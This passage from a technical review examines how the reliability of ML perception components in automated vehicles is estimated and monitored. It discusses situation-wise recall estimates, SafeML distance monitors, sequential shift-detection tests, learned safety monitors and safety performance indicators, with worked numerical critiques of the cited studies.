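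*after a success, successes(i) increases by P(i)*

*after a failure, failures(i) increases by P(i)*

If the detector misses someone when the probability of rain is 80%, the miss adds 0.8 failures to the tally for rain and 0.2 to the tally for dry weather.

This rule ignores what the miss itself reveals about the situation. Take the invented detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, and suppose that the probability of fog is 20%. After a miss, Bayes' rule gives a probability of fog of

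*(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 71%*

but the fractional update assigns only 20% of the miss to fog. If the car always put the probability of fog at 20%, and this was right on average, both estimates would converge on 2.8%, the pooled miss rate. Their uncertainty would meanwhile shrink towards zero. The method therefore needs a fairly reliable way to recognise the situation, because more data cannot correct this error.

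### Testing CUBICS on simulated and real images

Herd and colleagues first checked whether the method recovers known failure rates. They simulated a detector in eight situations, each a combination of rain, wind and time of day, and gave each situation a fixed failure rate, which was highest in rain and strong wind at night. All the opinions started with almost complete uncertainty. In each of 5,000 cycles, the program drew a situation at random, drew a success or failure using that situation's failure rate, and updated the matching opinion. By the end, all eight estimates had converged on the true rates, and the estimates for rare situations had wider distributions than those for common ones.

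This simulation satisfies the method's assumptions, so it mainly confirms that the mathematics and the code work. The program also had access to the true situation in every cycle, so the fractional update never had to divide a cycle's result among several possible situations.

For the second test, Herd and colleagues used BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. They trained a large version of the YOLOv12 object detector to find ten kinds of object and evaluated it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images. Each person in an image counted as one trial, which succeeded if the detector found them.

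| Situation | People found | People missed | Uncertainty | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 25.0% |

The pooled figure has almost no uncertainty because it is computed from 24,650 people, but only 22 of them appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If the network had missed all 22, pooled recall would have fallen by 0.02 percentage points.

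Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model where recall is too low and the uncertainty is small, and collecting more data where recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is large. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which seems too generous. Given the 22 observations, there is a 95% probability that recall is between about 10% and 44%, well below the 65% for clear days. If the 22 people were independent trials, a detector with 65% recall would find five or fewer of them less than once in ten thousand tests. The people may come from only a few images, which would weaken this evidence. But Herd and colleagues also suggest restricting deployment in this situation or giving it priority in testing, and both responses are sensible in either case.

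The base rate also matters with so few observations. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for clear days rose only from 64.99% to 65.03%, while the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. They describe the change for fog as roughly 3%, but that is the distance from the neutral base rate to either extreme. The full shift is 6.7 percentage points.

Herd and colleagues also looked at trucks on foggy nights. The test set contained only one, and the network missed it. Plain division gives a recall of 0%. CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which they regard as a more graceful result. All of the 33% comes from the base rate, because the belief is zero when there are no successes. With a base rate of 0.9, the same missed truck would give an estimate of 60%. An engineer who copied either estimate into a safety case without the uncertainty would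 be claiming a recall that nobody had measured.

### One overall figure

For an overall estimate, CUBICS weights each situation by how often it occurs:

*overall recall = sum over situations of (share of the situation × recall in the situation)*

An operation called deduction does this for whole opinions, so the result has its own uncertainty. In the BDD100K test, the combined recall for people is 65.3%, the same as the pooled figure. The two match because the shares came from the same images, so the weighted sum recombines the counts that the method had split.

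The uncertainty is about 21 times as large, at 0.00174 instead of 0.00008. For bicycles, trucks and cars, the ratio ranges from 15 to 25. A ratio of 21 makes the range of plausible recalls only four to five times as wide. An uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 observations, so 95% of the probability would lie between roughly 62.6% and 68.1%, compared with 64.7% and 65.9% for the pooled figure.

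Herd and colleagues attribute the difference to situations with little data and to the limited sample from which they estimate the shares. They call the wider result calibrated but do not test how often such ranges contain the true recall. Much of the difference may come from splitting the data. A situation with *n* of the *N* observations has an uncertainty of about *2 ÷ n* and a share of *n ÷ N*, so it adds about *2 ÷ N* to the uncertainty of the weighted average. This equals the entire pooled uncertainty, so twenty situations would give about twenty times the pooled uncertainty, even if the detector performed equally well in all of them.

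The separate estimates are more useful when the operational profile changes. Suppose a car meets people only in the three situations from the table. At first, 90% of encounters happen on clear days, 9% on rainy nights and 1% in fog at dawn or dusk. Then the operator extends the service to a wetter region and longer hours, and the shares become 60%, 30% and 10%. (The shares are invented, but the recalls are the measured ones.)

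*before: 0.90 × 65.0% + 0.09 × 58.1% + 0.01 × 25.0% = 64.0%*

*after: 0.60 × 65.0% + 0.30 × 58.1% + 0.10 × 25.0% = 58.9%*

Overall recall falls by five percentage points although the network's recall within each situation has not changed. Even the wider range from the BDD100K test does not include 58.9%, because it allows for chance in the sample of images but not for a move to another region. The engineers have to recalculate with the new shares. The estimate for fog also matters more now, because its range of 10% to 44% changes overall recall by more than 3 percentage points under the new profile, compared with only 0.3 under the old one.

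If the engineers do not know the new shares, they can use a range for each. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for workflows built from language-model agents. It estimates a failure probability for each type of task and gives the share of each type as an interval, which narrows as the usage log grows. If the engineers know only that the new profile lies between the two above, they can report the detector's recall as 59% to 64%, or use 59% to be cautious.

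### From missed people to collisions

Recall per image is only a proxy for danger, so a loss of five percentage points does not show how much the danger increases. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car that approaches a stopped car. The moving car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If every image were an independent trial, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about 1 in 2.4 million at 65% recall and 1 in 56 at 25% recall.

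For the two profiles above, it therefore matters whether engineers calculate this probability in each situation and then average, or average the recalls first.

| Shares of clear day, rainy night, fog at dawn or dusk | Overall recall | 14 misses in a row, calculated per situation | 14 misses in a row, calculated from overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 64.0% | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 1.6 million |
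| 60%, 30%, 10% | 58.9% | 1 in 560 | 1 in 260,000 |

Almost all the danger comes from fog. If the share of fog grows tenfold, the danger also grows tenfold, but overall recall barely changes. Even an exact overall recall figure leads to an estimate of the danger that is too low by a factor of several hundred. This error is a better reason for estimating recall separately for each situation than the larger uncertainty of the combined figure.

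The calculation exaggerates the contrast because it treats misses in consecutive images as independent, which they are not. If the detector instead either found an object in all 14 images or missed it in all of them, the probability of 14 misses would rise only from 36% to 41% between the two profiles. Real detectors fall somewhere between these two extremes. Engineers cannot determine where from recall per image, so they have to measure how long misses last in each situation.

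Some misses also matter more than others. The safety case for the stopped car counts a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest in the image. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades each miss by the braking that would still prevent a collision. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour with a reaction time of half a second must brake gently, at 1.8 metres per second squared, to avoid hitting a stationary person 60 metres ahead. If the person is 25 metres ahead, the car must brake hard, at 5.3 metres per second squared. CUBICS counts both misses equally. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting the evidence by severity.

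False detections matter as well as misses. The same work on braking effort describes a false detection that a tracker followed for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a car moving at 8 metres per second. It measures such errors by the unnecessary braking they cause. A detector could improve its recall in every situation by reporting more objects that do not exist, and estimates based only on misses would show this as progress.

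Other parts of the system may even matter more than the detector. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves, dominated the risk in its model. Perception errors had a limited effect because they were rare and led to an accident only if the policy failed on the same hazard. Before applying this result to a car in fog, engineers would have to show that such errors are still rare in fog for the car as a whole, including its tracking software and other sensors.

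### Assumptions within and between situations

CUBICS treats the failure rate within a situation as stable, although "rain, night" covers both drizzle and downpours. Herd and colleagues say that failures may cluster among people in dark clothing at night. If dark clothing becomes more common in winter, recall at night will fall even though the situation's label stays the same.

The rate can also change over time, but CUBICS gives old observations as much weight as new ones. After a software update, the old observations would keep the estimate near its former value, as the results from the clearer city did for the invented detector. Herd and colleagues warn that old evidence can make the method overconfident, and they plan to give it less weight over time. Until they do, engineers have to decide when to restart the count.

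Narrower situations would be more uniform, but they need more data. Ten dimensions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, so the 24,650 people in the BDD100K test would average 24 per situation, about as many as the test has for fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues suggest that hierarchical models could be used to share information between situations. Their method also assumes that the list of situations is complete, so the overall figure cannot reflect unlisted conditions.

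Multiplying context opinions assumes that the dimensions are independent, but fog and time of day are related. If 2% of encounters happen in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk, independence implies that 0.2% happen in both. If half of the encounters in fog happen at dawn or dusk, the true share is 1%, five times as high. In the calculation with 14 misses, the danger from fog would then also be five times as high. Where engineers have enough data, they can avoid the assumption by counting the combinations directly.

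The situation labels must also be correct. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving up to half of the evidence from clear days into a different situation. The estimate rose moderately for snowy nights, which already had plenty of data. For fog at dawn or dusk, they report that even small amounts of misplaced evidence had a visible effect. They say that the uncertainty increases with the share of wrong labels, and conclude that mislabelling does not make the results falsely precise.

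Their own formulas lead to the opposite conclusion. If 1% of the people from clear days, about 42, are mislabelled as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall for that situation doubles from 25% to 51%. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, because the formula counts the mislabelled observations as additional evidence. The estimate for a rare and dangerous situation is therefore particularly vulnerable to mislabelled data from a common and safe one. Engineers could check the labels of all images in the rare situations by hand, which would be little work because there are so few.

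Finally, the opinions are calculated as if every detection were an independent trial, but the BDD100K test has about 2.5 people per image, and one patch of glare can hide several of them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine such dependence mathematically and note that data from autonomous vehicles can be clustered by route and weather. In one analysis, they compare how confident a sceptical assessor can be that the failure probability is below 1% when trials are modelled as independent and when each outcome may depend on the previous one.

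The model of independent trials gave the most optimistic result. With every other model, confidence rose at first as the run without failures grew longer, then declined towards zero, because a very long run without failures can also come from conditions that stayed easy throughout. These are worst-case calculations, so a typical assessor would have less reason for doubt, but they support the idea behind CUBICS of recording the conditions along with the outcomes. Salako and Muhammad also discuss a study by Popov, who compared assessments of autonomous vehicles with and without separate operating modes. The assessment without modes was not always the more cautious, even though it used a method meant to be conservative.

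Pooling different kinds of failure can similarly lead to a less cautious conclusion. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that completes about 900 billion decisions without failure and then fails once. If the records do not show whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, and the assessor uses a model that ignores the difference, restoring confidence takes about a thousandth as many further successes as in one of their models that separates the two. In another model that separates them, no number of further successes is enough.

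### Discounting recall for other weaknesses

In an earlier study, *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) used subjective opinions to reduce confidence in one recall figure instead of splitting it by situation. They trained a network on a German traffic-sign dataset, and it recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. They asked how far this figure should fall given the size of the test set, the quality of the network's confidence values, and how well the data cover the operational design domain.

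The size of the test set enters through the counts, which give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. Herd and Burton report a 95% range of 95.6% to 99.1% and recommend the lower end as a cautious value. Next they consider calibration, meaning how well the network's stated confidence matches its actual success. They form a second opinion about it from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. This second opinion then discounts the first:

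*new belief = trust × belief*

*new disbelief = trust × disbelief*

where *trust* is the belief that the network is well calibrated. The remainder becomes uncertainty. With a trust of 0.995, the lower end of the range falls to 94%.

The two lower limits appear to belong to 99% ranges. A 99% range recalculated from the 470 and 10 signs matches the published limits, while a 95% range starts at about 96.2%. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary from Herd's research institute, Fraunhofer IKS, gives lower limits of 96% and then about 95%, which fit 95% ranges.

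The last step discounts the result for gaps in the test data. Herd and Burton measure coverage as the share of combinations of conditions, such as wet roads in the evening, that the dataset contains. At 99% coverage the lower end is 91%, and at 90% it is only 70%. These drops come from the discounting rule, not from tests under the missing conditions. Under this rule, a missing rare combination lowers the result as much as a missing common one. The link between calibration and recall is also questionable, because recall counts how many signs the network recognised, and this count can be correct even if the network's confidence values are poor.

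Herd and Burton say that further empirical work is needed to show how well the discounted ranges capture the actual statistical uncertainty. Until then, the result is more useful for comparing weaknesses in the evidence than as a new estimate of recall. CUBICS is easier to check, because engineers can compare each of its estimates with new images from the same situation.

### Combining local robustness with the operational profile

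CUBICS needs real observations in every situation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, reduce this need by testing a classifier on many small variations of the inputs they have. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

*probability of misclassification = sum over cells of (share of use in the cell × failure rate in the cell)*

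This is the same weighted sum as in CUBICS, but the cells are far smaller than situations and are meant to be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. The failure rate in a cell measures local robustness, or how often a small change to an input leads to a wrong answer. The shares used as weights come from a smoothed version of the operational data.

The simplest example from Dong and colleagues has two input values and 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over all cells is 0.30%, but weighted by use it is 0.49%, because many inputs fall near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier makes most of its errors. The ordinary test error is 1.8%. The method assumes that the dataset represents actual use, and if the test points also represent actual use, the test error estimates the same probability as the weighted sum. Dong and colleagues take the low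 failure rate within cells as a sign of a robust model, but this does not explain why two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of almost four.

The treatment of empty cells may be part of the reason. Where a cell contains no labelled data, Dong and colleagues take the classifier's most frequent prediction as the correct label, assuming that the classifier does better than chance everywhere. If it gives the same wrong label to 90% of the inputs in a cell, that label is taken as correct, and the method records a failure rate of 10%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest detecting such regions or asking people to label them. For a road-user detector, these regions could be the conditions that the dataset lacks, such as fog at dawn.

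Photographs have far too many possible cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images to a few features, estimate the operational profile from these, and test a random sample of cells. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, tanks and other objects. The vehicle encountered each kind of image about equally often, so weighting by frequency made little difference. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, lowered the estimated probability of misclassification.

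On a physical ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training made the detector more robust but reduced its average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81. An engineer who tracked only robustness would have missed this loss. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable.

The method has an advantage when the environment changes, because estimating how often each kind of input occurs requires images but no labels. Dong and colleagues therefore propose updating the profile during operation and watching for sudden shifts. The failure rates within the cells can stay as they are if the network has not changed. In CUBICS, too, a car could update the shares of its situations without labels if it recognises fog and darkness reliably. Updating recall itself still requires someone to establish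 which people the detector missed.

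## Traffic-sign recognition: detecting lost performance without correct answers

A car that reads speed-limit signs may process thousands of images a day, and nobody records which signs it misread. Engineers know the network's accuracy on a labelled test set, but on the road they have only the images and the network's answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, reports that correct labels are often unavailable during operation, so developers usually track shifts in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for performance. The proxy is valid only as long as larger shifts come with more errors.

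### Measuring the distance to the training data

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) proposed SafeML, a method of this kind for many types of classifier, since it compares data and does not depend on how the classifier works. During development, engineers record how the input values are distributed within each class, for example among all training images of a 60 km/h sign. In use, the system collects a buffer of recent unlabelled inputs and computes their statistical distance from the recorded data. The car continues to rely on the classifier if the distance is small, and switches to another method or asks the driver to take over if it is large.

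A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one has to move the values in one sample to turn it into the other. For two samples of *n* numbers, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

*W = (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) ÷ n*

Suppose the reference data are four brightness values, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the recent images have values of 40, 40, 50 and 50. The differences are 0, 10, 10 and 20, so the distance, which is their average, is 10. To test whether chance could explain this distance, engineers use resampling. They repeatedly draw four values from the reference data, with repeats allowed, and compute each draw's distance from the reference data. The p-value is the share of draws that are at least as far away as the recent images. Here, 32 of the 256 possible draws are at least 10 away, so the p-value is 12.5% and the system raises no alarm. If the recent values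 were 20, 30, 40 and 50, the distance would be 20. No possible draw is more than 15 away, so the p-value would be zero and the system would raise an alarm.

Engineers have to choose the sample size and the threshold before the component goes into operation. *Keep your Distance* (2022) warns that a distance threshold that is too low can cause too many false alarms, while one that is too high can miss critical conditions. With too few samples, the test is unlikely to detect a real difference. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still calls threshold tuning a challenge, although automated methods exist and DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. Repeated testing makes the choice harder, because with a p-value threshold of 1%, a car that tests one batch per second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour even if nothing had changed.

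Aslansefat and colleagues also tried to estimate accuracy from the distance. On an artificial dataset with two classes, a random forest classified at least 99.6% of cases correctly in every round of testing, and five related distance measures gave estimates between 91% and 99.7%. A linear classifier, which cannot separate these classes, achieved only 51% in its worst round, but the same five measures gave estimates between 76% and 99%. The overestimate was largest for the least accurate classifier, and overestimating accuracy is the more dangerous error in a safety monitor.

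The research institute Fraunhofer IESE instead fits the conversion to one network. In its *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, engineers add blur and fog to images of German traffic signs, measure the distance and the error rate in 1,500 batches of 50 images, and fit a curve to the results. They compute the distance from features inside the network, not from pixels. The curve gives an estimated error of at most 11% for ten ordinary batches and 88% to 100% for ten batches of house numbers.

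House numbers are an easy test because no traffic-sign label is correct for them. The second example is closer to a real change of environment. A person detector trained on everyday photographs has an estimated error of 43% to 47% on street scenes from another dataset, compared with at most 15% on the original collection. Fraunhofer IESE takes this gap as confirmation that the method can distinguish the datasets. But it does not compare the estimates with the detector's measured error on the street scenes, so the example does not show whether the detector performs that badly there.

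### A misread sign in a platoon

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, feed SafeML's result into a probabilistic model of the whole system, because an alarm about one component does not measure how much danger the vehicle is in. Their example is a simulated platoon, in which a person drives the first vehicle and automated vehicles follow at a set distance. A network trained on German traffic signs reads the speed limits.

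SafeML compares each image with the training images of the class that the network predicted, because the true class is unknown in use. The pixel values of the single image form the sample, and SafeML tests red, green and blue separately. By the paper's formula, it flags the image as unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. (A sentence below the formula requires all three colours to deviate, which would be a laxer rule.)

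The flag then enters a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. The predicted sign determines the assumed speed limit, and comparing this limit with the measured speed shows whether the vehicle appears to comply. A speed check combines this result with SafeML's flag. The speed check, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors determine the probabilities of six system states, from S0, "fully safe", to S5, "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

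If the network reads a speed limit as higher than it is, the vehicle appears to comply while speeding, and the error passes through every later step. Without SafeML, the model assigned "fully safe" a probability of 42.5%, the highest of the six, both when the network had read the sign correctly and when it had misread the sign and the vehicle was exceeding the true limit. With SafeML's flag, "fully safe" fell to 2.4% and S5 rose from 4.1% to 54.1%, although the distance and the sensors were normal.

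These probabilities come from the model's tables and are not accident frequencies. They show that the flag can change the vehicle's behaviour, but the benefit depends on how often the flag is right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images the network had misread, so their experiment cannot give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. SafeML flagged eight of the ten images in their main comparison, including two the network had read correctly. One photograph usually covers a narrower range of brightness than thousands of training images together, so a test of single images could well flag many ordinary ones. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard the false alarms as non-disruptive because the fallback is safe. That seems reasonable for an occasional alarm, but a platoon that fell back at every second sign would be of little practical use.

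### Harmless shifts and changed answers

A large distance can accompany better performance. If a car moves from a region with worn, overgrown signs to one with new signs in good light, the images differ strongly from the reference data but are easier to read. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) show this effect with data from a medical expenditure survey. They changed the mix of people in the sample after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals then contained the true value more often than before, but a standard test for distribution shift still raised an alarm. In another experiment, slightly changing the brightness of fewer than half the images also triggered the standard test.

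In the opposite and more dangerous case, the correct answer changes while the images stay the same, as with the people on electric scooters. If a country switches from miles to kilometres per hour and keeps its sign design, a component that still converts 50 to 80 km/h is wrong at every 50 sign, but the distance from the reference data stays at zero.

To tell these cases apart, WATCH runs one test on the prediction errors and another on the inputs. If only the error test raises an alarm, the correct answers have probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data. The error test also gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs, so that a mild shift no longer triggers an alarm. In the brightness experiment, the error test did not raise an alarm under mild changes, but did when the change was severe and affected 70% of the images.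 However, the error test requires the correct answer for every case it uses.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can estimate accuracy without new labels only if they assume something about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves this for cases where nothing else is known about the classifier. To determine the new accuracy, the labelled reference data, the unlabelled new inputs and the assumptions must together determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each input. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

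A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that in poor light, 90% of the 30 km/h signs and 30% of the 80 km/h signs look like a 30. The rest look like an 80, and the network classifies each sign by what it looks like. In a test with equal numbers of both signs, the network is right 80% of the time. It is right for 75% of the signs that look like a 30 and 87.5% of those that look like an 80.

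The car then moves to a district where 84% of the signs look like a 30. Engineers might assume that a given image is as likely as before to show a 30. In that case

*accuracy = 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%*

They might instead assume that each type of sign looks the same as before and only the mix of signs has changed. Then 90% of the signs must be 30s, because 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, and

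*accuracy = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%*

The same unlabelled images are therefore consistent with either a loss of 3 percentage points or a gain of 8. A map showing how many signs of each type the district has could help determine which occurred, but more unlabelled images could not.

Published methods for estimating performance without correct answers make different assumptions. According to *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), one method assumes that only the inputs shift and requires users to indicate roughly which features are affected. Another requires the new class proportions to be known, and a third requires particular features to be independent given the class. The paper's own method allows the classes and a few features to shift together. A safety case that relies on such an estimate needs to state the method's assumption as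 a separate claim, because a low estimated error rate is not evidence that the assumption is true.

### Sequential tests with some labels

If people label some of the images, engineers can test for growing errors directly. But if they repeat an ordinary test every second, false alarms accumulate. The test in WATCH addresses this by controlling the total risk of a false alarm over an unlimited period. It works like a series of bets that something has changed, starting with one unit of money.

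For each labelled case, the test calculates a p-value, the share of reference errors that are larger than the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, this value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on larger errors multiplies the money by

*1.5 − p*

If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. An unusually large error with a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a small one with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. After 14 cases in a row at 0.1, the money has grown to 111 times the starting amount. If the alarm threshold is 100 times the starting amount, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the test runs. The actual test divides the money between bets on larger errors, bets on smaller errors and no bet. Prinster and colleagues later added a missing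 condition to the theorem behind their weighted version, and say the correction does not affect the experiments.

Labelling every image is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many labels from a second model. In its basic form, their estimate is

*error rate = rate from machine labels on the unlabelled images + (true rate − rate from machine labels, both on the hand-labelled images)*

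Suppose the machine labels give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 images labelled by people, the machine labels give 7%, but the true rate is 10%. Adding the difference of 3 percentage points to the 8% gives an estimate of 11%. This correction removes the machine labels' bias on average, even if the second model is poor. If that model is good, the large number of unlabelled images also makes the estimate more precise. The test raises an alarm when a cautious lower limit on the error rate exceeds the approved rate plus a tolerance.

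Zhang and colleagues used one correct label and 15 unlabelled images per step. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) examines a different difficulty, the effect of a long stable period before the shift. In all these experiments, the researchers created or selected the shifts.

| Experiment | Delay until the alarm | Delay with the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues, medical expenditure | 116 cases | 537 cases |
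| Prinster and colleagues, bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Zhang and colleagues, images with growing noise | about 160 steps | about 200 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, harder questions for a language model | about 220 steps | about 250 steps |
| *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, corrupted photographs | 51 rounds | 245 rounds |

The tests detect different changes and accept different risks of a false alarm, so the rows are not a ranking. The limit on that risk was 1% for Prinster and colleagues, 25% in Zhang and colleagues' standard setting, and 5% in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, using machine labels saved 30 to 40 steps compared with using only the correct labels. A third method, which used no correct labels, never raised an alarm about the noisy images during the experiment.

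Zhang and colleagues apply their limit to the average error since monitoring began, so good early results can hide a later loss of performance, as they did for the pedestrian detector that moved to a foggier city. If a network's error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 steps, the average reaches a limit of 10% only after another 500 steps. If the jump comes after 10,000 steps, it takes another 5,000. The statistical delay adds to this time.

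Other sequential tests can also become slower to detect a shift after a long quiet period. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves an upper bound on its test's delay. For long quiet periods, the bound grows roughly with the square root of their length, so a period four times as long roughly doubles the bound. The 51 and 245 rounds in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* come from the longest quiet period in the experiment, and the new test's advantage there suggests that better design can avoid much of the delay.

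On the road, labels also arrive late because somebody has to inspect the images first, and the inspection time adds to every delay in the table. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data had false-alarm rates between 68% and 99% on real data streams in their original order. These streams contain natural drift, and neighbouring observations resemble each other. Thresholds set on unshuffled streams removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to find the corruption they were supposed to detect. Consecutive images from a car also resemble each other, so a guarantee that assumes independent observations may not hold for them.

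### Training a monitor on degraded images

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network to recognise conditions in which the sign reader performs badly, because not all unusual data are dangerous. This network needs labels during development but not in operation.

Their sign reader was 98% accurate on 4,110 images of speed signs. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur, with "none" as one of the levels of each, which produced 25 versions of the dataset and 102,750 images. Then they measured the sign reader's accuracy on each version and sorted the versions into three groups. If accuracy is 70% or more, the car may drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it has to limit its speed, and below 40%, it has to stop or hand over to a person. The first group contained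 15 versions, the second seven and the third three. The monitor learned to assign single images to these groups and was right for 92% of the test images.

A monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right for 60%, so the second network clearly learned something about haze and blur. But the 92% probably overstates its performance on new signs, because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both. The monitor also has no training examples of other problems, such as snow covering half a sign. Its output describes the conditions rather than the individual answer, so even when it correctly indicates normal conditions, the sign reader may misread up to 30% of the signs under the thresholds in this example.

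Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and plan more realistic tests. They also warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that produces many false warnings.

### Measuring what a monitor contributes

As with a detector, some of a monitor's errors matter more than others, so accuracy alone is not enough. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics that describe the monitor's effect on the whole system:

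*safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it*

*residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor*

*availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it*

Each is an average over the situations in the operational design domain, weighted by how often they occur. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the component causes without a monitor. Engineers have to define safety and progress for their own system, for example as the absence of collisions and the share of time the car is moving.

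Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector finds a person in a critical region ahead. The monitor checks image contrast and whether objects appear implausibly suddenly, and it stops the car if it finds a problem. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, glare, rain, noise and other disturbances, and scored the monitor in two ways.

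| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught three quarters of the detector's errors and rarely raised a false alarm. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the driving time by 80%. Without the monitor, about 15% of the 53 runs (eight runs) ended in an accident, so the safety gain is based on about four prevented accidents.

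The car loses so much availability because the first emergency stop ends a run. False alarms affected 6.5% of the images. If they were spread at random, the car would stop after about 15 of the 220 images in a run. A real car could drive on after a false alarm and would lose less time, but it would also brake for no reason in front of other traffic.

A false alarm can even reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that rejects unsafe zones for a drone's emergency landing. If it rejects a safe zone, the drone may have nowhere else safe to land. In a platoon, an unnecessary fallback could create a hazard if the vehicle slows down unexpectedly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues would have to simulate many drives with and without SafeML, counting collisions and measuring time in the fallback mode, to find out whether the flag makes their platoon safer.

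Guerin and colleagues emphasise that their metrics apply only to the component and the operational design domain for which engineers measured them. A developer who retrains the sign reader therefore has to evaluate its monitor again, even if the monitor's own software is unchanged. Retraining also changes the features that the Fraunhofer IESE method uses to compute the distance, so engineers need new reference data and a new curve before they can estimate the updated network's error.

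## Construction-zone detection: updating confidence from indicators in use

A monitor for a sign reader works within seconds and concerns one vehicle. The engineers who maintain the safety case must decide, after a month of alarms from a whole fleet, whether the claims they made at approval are still true. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for recalculating confidence in a claim as operational data arrive. They test it only in simulation, on a system that recognises highway construction sites, where irregular lanes, temporary signs, machinery and workers make it hard to foresee every layout.

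### Safety performance indicators

The data in their method come from safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 requires for autonomous products. The standard described them broadly, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, objected that people were tempted to use the name for metrics that have little to do with safety. Their narrower definition requires a measured value, a threshold, and a safety-case claim that depends on comparing the two. According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, UL 4600 now uses this wording.

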